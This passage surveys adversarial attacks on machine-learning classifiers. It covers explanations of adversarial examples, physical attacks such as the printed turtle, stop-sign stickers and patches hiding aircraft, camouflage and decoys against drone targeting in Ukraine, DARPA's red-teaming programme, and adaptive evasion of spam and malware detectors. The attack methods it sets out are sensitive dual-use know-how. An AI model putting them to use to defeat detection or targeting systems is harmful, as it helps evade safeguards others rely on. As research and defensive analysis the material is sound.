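Transfer also varied a lot in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, from 87.1% of examples fooling the other classifier in one pairing to 2% in another. An opponent without access to the target can expect some success, but he may not find out how much until he attacks it.

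### Are the networks too linear?

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples might be extremely rare inputs scattered among the ordinary ones, as fractions are among the real numbers. Adding random noise to a picture would then almost never produce one, even though every picture would have one close by.

Goodfellow and colleagues objected that different networks would have no reason to make the same mistakes at such scattered points. When they moved a picture steadily in the direction of the attack, the wrong answers formed wide, unbroken ranges, and the scores changed in nearly straight lines. They concluded that the networks were too linear. Developers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train, but this near-linearity lets thousands of small changes add up, as in the truck example.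 On this view, attacks transfer because networks trained for the same task resemble the same linear classifier.

One test of this idea used examples built against one network to attack a simple linear classifier. When both models misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a much less linear kind of network, agreement with the original network was 54.3%. This rate is lower, as expected under the theory, but still far above chance, so shared linearity is probably not the whole reason for transfer.

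*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear theory more directly. It found that a network's response had more bends along the direction of the one-step attack than along random directions, and concluded that the theory's basic assumption was false. But a line with many slight bends can still be almost straight. The finding rules out strict linearity, though a looser version of the theory, in which the small effects mostly add up, could still be true.

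Another theory is that networks work well on natural pictures and fail only on inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that this can't be the full explanation, because a 2019 study found adversarial examples among inputs that resemble the training data.

### Learning from wrong labels

The linear theory explains how small changes add up, but not why the weights respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these patterns are real and help predict the label. Training gives them weight for that reason, as it does with shortcuts.

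They define features for two classes, with the label *y* equal to 1 or −1. A feature is useful if its value multiplied by *y* is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Green paint stopped predicting the label when the army repainted its trucks, but a non-robust feature can keep predicting the label in any number of new, unaltered photographs and fail only when someone makes small changes aimed at it.

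To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures of dogs, for example, just enough for an ordinary classifier to call them cats, and then labelled them "cat". People would still see dogs, with the wrong label. The researchers trained a new classifier only on such pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If the alterations were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful.

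In one version, the researchers chose each picture's new label at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as relabeling all dogs as cats and all cats as birds. The second version is the harder test, because a classifier that learned the visible shapes would call ordinary dogs "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a restricted version of ImageNet.

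| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Even under the fixed rule, where every training label looked wrong to a person, the new classifier got 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing.

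The theory could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-rule pictures. The original attack most often fooled the types that learned the most from those pictures.

Several researchers published objections. One was that the alterations may have contained faint traces of features that people can see. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label version. This objection is weaker against the fixed-rule version, where the strongest visible features pointed to the wrong answer.

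In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a classifier on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it too did well on ordinary pictures. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from errors. If he is right, the new classifier in that experiment may have learned partly from the pattern of the old one's mistakes, so its accuracy is weaker evidence for features hidden in the pictures.

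Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit faults in one classifier rather than any property of the data. Ilyas and colleagues report that these examples don't transfer to other classifiers and that a new classifier can't learn much from them. They accept that such examples exist, and claim only that useful non-robust features are one cause of the weakness. The experiment supports this claim fairly well, but it doesn't show how many adversarial examples arise from those features.

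If this explanation is right, more photographs of the same kind won't remove the weakness, because the hidden features would predict the label in those too.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

One possible cause, explored in some recent work, is how networks store information. A network may have to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the representations overlap, an effect called superposition.

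Suppose a network has only two dimensions in which to record wheels, leaves and water. It can represent each concept as a direction on a flat sheet, but three directions on a sheet can't all be at right angles to each other. If they are evenly spaced, adding one unit of either leaves or water lowers the reading for wheels by half a unit. An attacker who adds one unit of leaves and one of water cancels one unit of wheels without changing the wheels in the picture.

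Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed how well the model resisted attack, and training a model to resist attack changed its superposition. They tested only the second effect in ResNet18, a real image network, so it is still unknown whether reducing superposition would protect a real network.

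Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is enough to create the weakness in artificial settings, and that successful attacks on image classifiers have the structure their theory predicts. They present superposition as an addition to explanations based on the data. That seems reasonable, because a network could learn useful patterns that people can't see and also store them in a way that makes them interfere with each other.

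*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes adversarial examples to the range of images that a network accepts as examples of a concept. This range varies in too many independent directions, so a small change can move a picture of something else into it. The paper argues that removing adversarial examples may require reducing the number of these directions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a theoretical paper about a standard type of image network. If its result holds as widely as the title suggests, quirks of particular datasets can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

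Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have not agreed on the basic mechanism. Attackers don't need to know it, since they can follow a gradient without knowing why it points where it does.

### Do attackers need invisible changes?

Most of this research assumes that the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be limited in this way, and couldn't find one. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over with much less effort than it takes to alter it subtly, which is a popular example in the literature.

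If a classifier makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, an attacker can submit unaltered ones until one gets through. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that its developers had trained to resist small changes. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle fooled it after a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of its weights. The usual measures of a change's size don't match human vision well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it counts as a large change because so many pixels change value.

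This is a strong criticism of claims that resistance to tiny changes makes a system secure, but a weaker one of the research as a study of how classifiers work. Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, says in it that the small-change problem was meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, the correct label stays the same, and any new answer is a mistake. Researchers can therefore check thousands of altered pictures without asking people to label them. They had hoped solutions would carry over to more realistic attacks, but by 2018 the best ones seemed not to.

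In the same paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about which errors matter. They argue that a classifier that makes more mistakes overall should be easier to attack. He replies that security depends more on whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. Errors found by the gradient sign method often meet all three conditions, but they make up such a small share of all possible pictures that testing random pictures would almost never reveal them.

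In the illustrative road example, the army doesn't need an invisible change. The analyst looks only at vehicles that the detector flags, so a truck hidden under branches can look odd to a person as long as the detector misses it. A decoy must look like a truck to both the detector and the analyst. Gilmer and colleagues note, however, that an attacker may be able to use a less noticeable method for longer before anyone detects it. The army also can't edit the pixels in an enemy's camera, so it has to alter the truck itself, with materials that keep their effect as the distance, angle and light change.

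## Do paint, patches and decoys fool machine vision in the field?

Researchers have made physical adversarial examples, which are real objects that fool a classifier even when viewed through a camera. Armies in Ukraine have tried cruder methods on roads and airfields. Reports from the war mostly offer photographs rather than the numerical results found in laboratory studies.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the obstacles to a physical attack. The distance and angle between camera and object keep changing, as do the light and the weather. There may be dirt on the object or the lens. The attacker can alter the object's surface but not its background, and no printer reproduces every colour exactly. A change also has to be large enough for the camera to record, which rules out many of the invisible changes that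 work in image files.

### From the file to the photograph

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured how many attacks still work after the images are printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, an image-classification network whose weights they had. They printed the altered and unaltered versions on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the network the pictures cropped from those photos. They held the phone by hand, in ordinary indoor light, and pointed it roughly straight at the page.

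The researchers compared three attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step. The second attack takes many small steps. The third also takes many steps, but aims for the class that the network ranked as least likely, such as "aeroplane" for a picture of a dog. Each row below comes from 102 randomly chosen pictures, with changes of up to 16 grey levels out of 255.

| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of unaltered prints | Successful attacks undone by printing and photographing |
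|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many-step attacks rely on subtler changes, which printing and photographing easily destroy. In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 20% of attacks of any type, while blur, noise and image compression undid up to 80% or 90% of the many-step ones.

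The researchers then let the attacker choose his pictures by keeping only those whose altered file fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. This made the one-step attack much stronger, cutting the network's accuracy on its photos to 5.1%, but accuracy rose to 87.5% for the attack aimed at the least likely class. An attacker who tests pictures only on a computer can therefore badly misjudge how well they will work in print.

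None of these attacks accounted for how the camera would change the image, so Kurakin and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. But photographing a sheet of paper with a phone is a much easier test for an attack than filming a moving truck from a drone.

### Averaging over many views

An attacker can allow for the camera by including it in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did this with a method they call expectation over transformation. At each step, their program draws a batch of random views of the object, which differ in distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. It calculates how the network would respond to each view, then changes the object's surface in the direction that helps most on average. The attacker is looking for

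the *x′* that maximises the average over *t* of [log *P*(*t*(*x′*)) − *λ* × *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*))].

Here *x* is the original surface, *x′* the altered one and *t* a randomly drawn view. *P* is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen wrong class, and *d* measures how different the two surfaces look from that view. A higher *λ* gives more weight to keeping the change hard to see.

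The averaging matters because the pattern that works best from one direction may fail from others. In a hypothetical case, a classifier gives a truck a score of 1.5 from the front, side and rear, and any score above zero means "military". Pattern A lowers the score by 3 from the front but by only 0.5 from the side and rear. Pattern B lowers it by 2 from every direction. An attacker who uses only pictures taken from the front will choose A, and his truck will still score 1.0 from the side and rear. If he averages over all three views, he will choose B, which lowers the score by 2 on average, against about 1.3 for A, and the truck will score −0.5 from all three.

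Athalye and colleagues first tried the method on 1,000 flat pictures, altering each one to make the network assign it a randomly chosen wrong class. They then rotated, shifted, resized, brightened and darkened the altered pictures and added noise. The network gave the chosen wrong answer 96.4% of the time. For simulated three-dimensional objects the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some objects.

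They also used a colour 3D printer to make a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. The network always recognised unaltered prints of both. In 100 photographs of the altered turtle from many viewpoints, it labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, something else in 16 and a turtle in 2. It labelled the altered baseball an espresso in 59 photographs, something else in 31 and a baseball in 10. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, calls this perhaps the first demonstration that such patterns can work on complex shapes seen from different angles.

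The turtle is good evidence that a physical adversarial example can keep fooling a classifier as the view changes. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on a truck, because the researchers had the network's weights and chose which views to prepare for. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the printed objects were small replicas and that simulated views can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues found that fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally required a larger change to the surface, which makes the attack easier for a person to notice.

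### Stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues tested attacks on full-sized road signs, using real photographs as well as simulated views. They built two sign classifiers, which got 91% and 95.7% of ordinary test pictures right. They then put black and white stickers on a stop sign, designed to look like graffiti that most people would ignore. The first classifier gave the attackers' chosen answer in 100% of the laboratory pictures and 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. The attack on the second classifier worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

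These classifiers received pictures already cropped to the sign. A self-driving car has to use a detector, a program that finds and names objects in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) was a response to Eykholt and colleagues, who replied that they had set out to attack classifiers. They later extended their method to YOLO, a widely used detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts this dispute and notes that what works on image files often fails on physical objects. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of the sign, which is of little use to an army hiding from an enemy drone because the army can't easily reach the camera.

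In all of these experiments the researchers chose the software they attacked. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested whether the published attacks also work on products, using the sign-recognition systems of four car models. Two of the 30 combinations of attack and target succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. An attack that did succeed could work every time against a particular function.

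The attacks likely fail because commercial systems keep a stop sign in memory once they have recognised it, so a mistake in a later frame does no harm. Suppose a car films 20 frames on its way to a sign, and stickers fool the classifier in each frame with a probability of 84.8%, independently of the other frames. The chance that they fool it in all 20 is 0.848^20, or about 4%. The classifier's mistakes probably cluster at certain distances, so the true chance would be higher. But a high success rate per frame can still go with a low success rate per drive.

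Memory has the opposite effect if the attacker wants the car to register a sign that isn't there, because a few wrong frames may be enough. The same reasoning applies to a drone that tracks objects from frame to frame. A painted truck would have to stay unrecognised for the whole approach, while a decoy might only have to be mistaken for a target briefly. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the drones now in use rely on such tracking.

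The study covered only four car models, and it reused attacks developed against academic classifiers. An attacker who bought one of the cars and studied its software might do much better. Still, for an army that has to guess how its enemy's software works, 2 successes in 30 is probably a better guide than the results for the turtle.

### Aircraft and radar images

Research on hiding military equipment from machine vision has mostly been done on computers, not in the field. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) designed patches to hide aircraft from a standard detector. An earlier study had used large, conspicuous patches that extended beyond the aircraft. Wise and Plested kept theirs within the aircraft's outline and made the colours harder to notice. Their patches reduced the detector's average precision from 99.99% to 6.71%.

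That figure comes from five photographs, into which the researchers inserted the patches digitally. They designed a separate patch for each photograph, but an air force can't design one for each picture an enemy will take. Part of the effect came simply from covering some of the aircraft, since a plain white patch also lowered the average precision, to 68.64%.

Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud, combining the echoes that a moving antenna collects into a detailed image. Paint makes little difference to it, so an attacker has to change how the vehicle reflects radio waves. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, calculated what a few extra reflecting objects would add to radar images of military vehicles, and where they would confuse a classifier most. Across eight networks, one simulated reflector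 fooled the classifier 53.7% of the time on average, two 77.1% and three 87.2%.

These images are more consistent with the physics of radar than those from earlier attacks that changed individual pixels. But the reflectors were simulated, and Peng and colleagues list several obstacles to a real attack, including that the attacker doesn't know the enemy radar's resolution or viewing angle. Fooling the classifier may not save the vehicle either. In one of their examples, a network mistook a rocket launcher for a tank with 97.43% confidence, and an enemy who believed that result would presumably still attack.

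### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, photographs showed parked Russian bombers with tyres laid across their wings, which puzzled observers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, mentioned the tyres in a discussion of AI targeting. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, she called them a "classic unclassified example" of concealment and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

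This is plausible, since training pictures would rarely show an aircraft covered in tyres, and Moore's job gave her a better view of such systems than most commentators have. But RFE/RL quotes no figures from her, and she was talking about vision models in general, not about the guidance system of any missile Ukraine had fired at those bases. Her remark also doesn't establish why Russia put the tyres there. The ground crews may have wanted some protection against small drones as well.

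### Striped trucks

In June 2026 RFE/RL published photographs of Russian military vehicles with zebra stripes and of a truck covered in black and white swirls. Ukraine had been stepping up its drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that civilians also use. The drones included the Hornet, an American model that reportedly costs $6,000. Its operator is said to choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it without further guidance.

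Two experts told RFE/RL that the stripes might work. Software that looks for Russian trucks would probably rely on cues such as forest green paint and the letter Z. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, said the stripes would "certainly" affect the detector if they weren't in the drone's data. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint takes the vehicles outside the training distribution and may work better than many people realise until the developers retrain the software.

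Both men are describing a distribution shift, like the white trucks that defeat a colour rule. Their reasoning is sound, but they were giving opinions about the Hornet's software, not test results. De Cubber's answer also depends on what is in the training data, which outsiders don't know. If the developers included enough oddly painted vehicles, or trained the detector to rely on shape or heat, the stripes might do very little.

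A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian programme that supports battlefield technology, told RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that the Ukrainians keep adapting, but he declined to discuss specifics. He also said that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human", although some experts think the Hornet can find and attack targets on its own.

If he is right, the effect of the paint depends on what the operator looks at. Humphreys says that a person can easily see through the disguise, and a zebra-striped truck may well be the most conspicuous vehicle on the road. Painting it would be a mistake if the operator watches the whole video. But an operator who supervises several drones and looks only at what the software flags, like the analyst in the road example, may never see the truck.

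### Mannequins with mock machine guns

The mannequins that appeared beside roads in Russian-held territory in November 2026 are instead meant to attract attention. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes photographs of pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns. The trucks imitate the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, took the story from the Moscow Times, which had relied on Russian and Ukrainian monitoring channels.

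According to the Berliner Zeitung, the Ukrainian Telegram channel Exilenova+ published a twelve-second video said to show such positions. The channel guessed that they were meant to fool drones that use AI to recognise targets. UNN thinks this likely, but says there is no reliable data on whether the tactic works. Even a film of a drone hitting a mannequin wouldn't prove that the mannequin had fooled an AI, because a person looking at a small, shaky picture could easily make the same mistake.

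None of the reports about tyres, stripes or mannequins includes a measurement of how these affect a classifier. Ihor Matviyuk estimates that automatic targeting misses more than half of the targets at the front, but his estimate covers camouflage of every kind, so it doesn't show how much a particular paint scheme contributes.

A proper measurement would compare what the software flagged, which Ukraine knows, with what was on the road, which Russia knows. Counting wrecks is a poor substitute. Drones might destroy a larger share of striped trucks than plain ones, even though the stripes help, if Russian commanders paint the trucks on the most dangerous roads first.

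### Foam drones that look armed on radar

The evidence is better for decoys in the air. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. According to an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, both look enough like an armed Shahed or Geran drone on radar that defenders treat them as a threat. The article cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars.

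These decoys work by copying the real target's signal, so they don't depend on a quirk in what a classifier has learned. If a foam drone and an armed one return the same echo, neither a program nor a person can use that echo to tell them apart, and more training won't help. The defender needs another measurement, such as a camera image or a record of how each drone flies.

Firing an interceptor at a decoy doesn't prove that the decoy fooled anyone. Suppose an interceptor costs $500,000, an armed drone would do $2 million of damage, and half of the drones are decoys that look the same on radar. Each drone let through would then do $1 million of damage on average, so it makes sense to fire at every one, even if the commander knows that half of the interceptors will hit decoys. Decoys can therefore use up interceptors without anyone mistaking a decoy for an armed drone, and the number of wasted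 interceptors is a poor measure of how often a classifier was wrong.

The article's writer founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that they work. Yet he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and notes that outsiders can't observe what these classifiers decide.

He did observe people being deceived. In January 2025, at Pokrovsk, he made a radio call pretending to be in a trench that his side might already have lost. Two minutes later, a drone's heat-sensing camera showed two enemy soldiers leaving a bunker to check. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks and guns, and NATO aircrews bombed some of them. More recently, according to the Berliner Zeitung, the Ukrainian air force chief Mykola Oleshchuk claimed that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot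 launchers and fighter aircraft.

Decoys can fool people too, so a successful one doesn't show that machine vision is especially easy to fool. The tyres and stripes are more distinctive, because they might defeat a program but shouldn't confuse a person for long. Another difference is that a thousand drones with the same software will tend to make the same mistake about the same object until someone changes the software. Among human crews, a pilot who has flown low enough to recognise a plywood tank can warn the next crew, and another crew might not have been fooled in the first place.

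### DARPA's attempt to find out

The US military has had trouble answering these questions about its own systems. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme's web page says that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems are therefore largely unknown. Researchers have usually tested such attacks in simulations or in physical conditions far more controlled than a battlefield.

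The programme aims to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The targets are self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that the US could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (March 2025) announced the 24-month programme. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, describes four months of planning followed by nine months of exercises with ground vehicles. The red team then repeats the exercises with drones, and the last stage is for writing up the lessons.

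Bastian thinks researchers have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) accordingly accepts tampering with the computer that runs the model as a valid attack, and expects the red team to consider several kinds of sensor. This makes the test more realistic than most published experiments. For example, paint that hides a truck from an ordinary camera may not hide it from one that detects the heat of its engine.

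BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company leading work on physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. DARPA's page listed no results in January 2026, and Kitware's announcement describes field tests as still to come.

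## What happens when the opponent keeps adapting?

When an army repaints its trucks, the other side can photograph them, label the pictures and retrain its detector. The army can then change the paint again. Spam filters had been through many such rounds by 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues) described the process as a game between a classifier and an opponent.

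In this game, developers first fit a filter to undisguised messages. The spammer then looks for the cheapest change that gets each message past the filter. He leaves a message alone if it would pass anyway, or if disguising it would cost more than he would gain from getting it through. Then the developers refit the filter.

The filter used naive Bayes, which calculates how many times more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail, then multiplies these ratios as if the words occurred independently. This is the same calculation as for paint and shape on the trucks. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each word moves the score up or down by a fixed amount.

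Suppose a truck scores 3 points above a detector's threshold. New paint would lower the score by 2 points and cost $200, a canvas cover would lower it by 1.5 and cost $100, and a false cargo box would lower it by 3.2 and cost $500. The cheapest way to evade the detector is to combine paint and canvas, for $300. Removing the gun mount might lower the score by 4 points at no cost, but the army needs the gun. After the developers retrain the detector on trucks with new paint and canvas, those changes lower the score by less, and the box may become the cheapest option.

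### 481 spam messages

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They compared an ordinary filter with one designed to account for the spammer's best response to the ordinary filter.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that allowed for him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
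| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The second filter estimated how likely each message was to be a disguised version of spam that the ordinary filter would have caught. It also blocked no legitimate messages in the two word-adding tests, while the ordinary filter blocked two. A spammer who can disguise his messages will rarely send obvious spam unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

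These results depend on the generous assumptions that the spammer knows the filter's weights and that the developers know his costs and which filter he is trying to beat. A spammer who found out about the second filter would plan against that one instead.

When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, which made those words common in spam, so the refitted filter stopped counting them as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammer then stopped using them, they became rare in spam, and after the next refit the filter started counting them again.

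### The choice of rule changes the data

Some learning methods allow for data that changes over time. Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods don't solve the spam problem, because they don't account for changes that depend on the classifier. Snow will cover a road regardless of the detector, but an army repaints its trucks because the detector relies on colour. If the detector relied on shape, the army would disguise the trucks' shape with cargo boxes instead.

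Developers therefore can't choose between the two rules just by comparing them on existing photographs. In the earlier example, the colour rule found 95% of military trucks and the shape rule 90%, but the army had no reason to disguise either feature. Suppose the army can paint every truck but can fit cargo boxes to only a third of them. The colour rule then finds almost none of the trucks, while the shape rule still finds 90% of the two-thirds without boxes, or 60% of all the trucks.

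*Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper on the same kind of game, gives an example from banking. If a fraud detector treats very large transactions as suspicious, fraudsters may switch to smaller and more frequent ones. The bank will then record fewer large frauds, and could easily mistake this for a fall in fraud.

### Fourteen days behind

Retraining takes time, and the opponent benefits from the delay. In a simple hypothetical model, an army changes the appearance of its trucks every 30 days, and the other side needs 14 days to retrain its detector. The hit rate is 30% before retraining and 90% afterwards. Over each 30-day cycle, the average is

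(14 × 30% + 16 × 90%) / 30 = 62%.

If the army changes its trucks at least every 14 days, each retrained detector arrives after the trucks have changed again, and the hit rate stays at 30%. The table shows the average hit rate for other combinations.

| Army changes every | 14 days to retrain | 7 days to retrain | 3 days to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 30% | 64% |
| 14 days | 30% | 60% | 77% |
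| 30 days | 62% | 76% | 84% |
| 60 days | 76% | 83% | 87% |

In the 30-day case, halving the delay raises the average from 62% to 76%. Increasing the retrained detector's hit rate to 100% would raise the average only to 67%. A developer in this position should probably work on reducing the delay before improving accuracy.

The model assumes that every new appearance is equally unfamiliar. If the army reuses a few paint schemes, developers who keep their old photographs will do better. In the repeated spam game, the filter learned only from the latest round, so old tricks repeatedly started working again.

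The average may also overstate how well the detector performs. An army that can choose when to move will run its convoys in the first 14 days, when the detector finds only 30% of them.

The 14 days begin when the army repaints its trucks, but the developers may not notice for a while, because a missed truck produces no flag. Malware analysts have the same difficulty. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) explains that the most common way to detect such changes is to watch the classifier's error rate. This requires the true labels immediately, but malware labels usually arrive after a significant delay.

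### Malware from later years

Researchers have measured how fast malware detectors lose accuracy. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that published scores of up to 0.99 for Android detectors were inflated, partly because researchers had shuffled apps from different years before splitting them into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a shuffled training set is likely to contain relatives of almost every malicious app in the test set, including, for the older apps, relatives written after those apps came out.

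In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They tested Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. Their main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of malicious apps caught and the share of flagged apps that were malicious. With shuffled data, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When the researchers trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on the next four years, Drebin averaged 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49.

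Drebin averaged 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The decline was uneven, with a score of 0.55 in the second-to-last three months and 0.14 in the final three. Over the whole period, Drebin found 39% of the malicious apps on average, and 75% of the apps it flagged were malicious. An operator who checked only the flagged apps would have had little reason to suspect how many malicious ones it missed.

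Kan and colleagues then tried retraining every month. To save work, they labelled only the apps that the detector classified with the least certainty. The table's last column converts the number of labels into days of work, using an estimate they cite that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over four years | Drebin | DeepDrebin | Days of labelling |
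|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 25 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 126 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 629 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 2,519 |

The first 1% of labels helps far more than any later 1%, which is encouraging for a defender with few analysts. But this method selects apps near the threshold, so it probably won't select an app that an opponent has disguised well enough to score as clearly harmless.

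The study doesn't show how much of the decline attackers caused on purpose, because Android and harmless apps also changed during those years. Detectors for other kinds of file performed better over time. One for Windows programs, trained on three months of data, averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months, and one for PDF files averaged 0.97 over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows changes more slowly and that the PDF format is more stable, although ten weeks may be too short to see much decay.

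Later work suggests that retraining does not fully solve the problem. *McNdroid* (2026), which presents a collection of Android malware spanning 12 years, reports that long-term changes cause difficulties even for methods designed to adapt to them. *CITADEL* (2025) describes how an earlier retraining method broke down on one large dataset, where it increasingly labelled harmless apps from after 2017 as malicious. As a result, it missed almost no malware, so anyone who checked only the share of malware it caught would have thought it was working very well.

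### Fakes in circulation

Deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI, change even faster. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024. Users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged each item as possibly fake. The researchers labelled the items by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation. They then tested three freely available detectors for each medium, and commercial products.

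The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where random guessing scores 0.5. The first three columns of figures are averages over the three free detectors. For the third column, the researchers trained the detectors further on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest.

| | Older tests | Material from 2024 | Material from 2024, after further training | Best commercial detector, material from 2024 |
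|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The best commercial detectors correctly classified 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide the labels. The researchers estimate that trained analysts would get at least 90% right.

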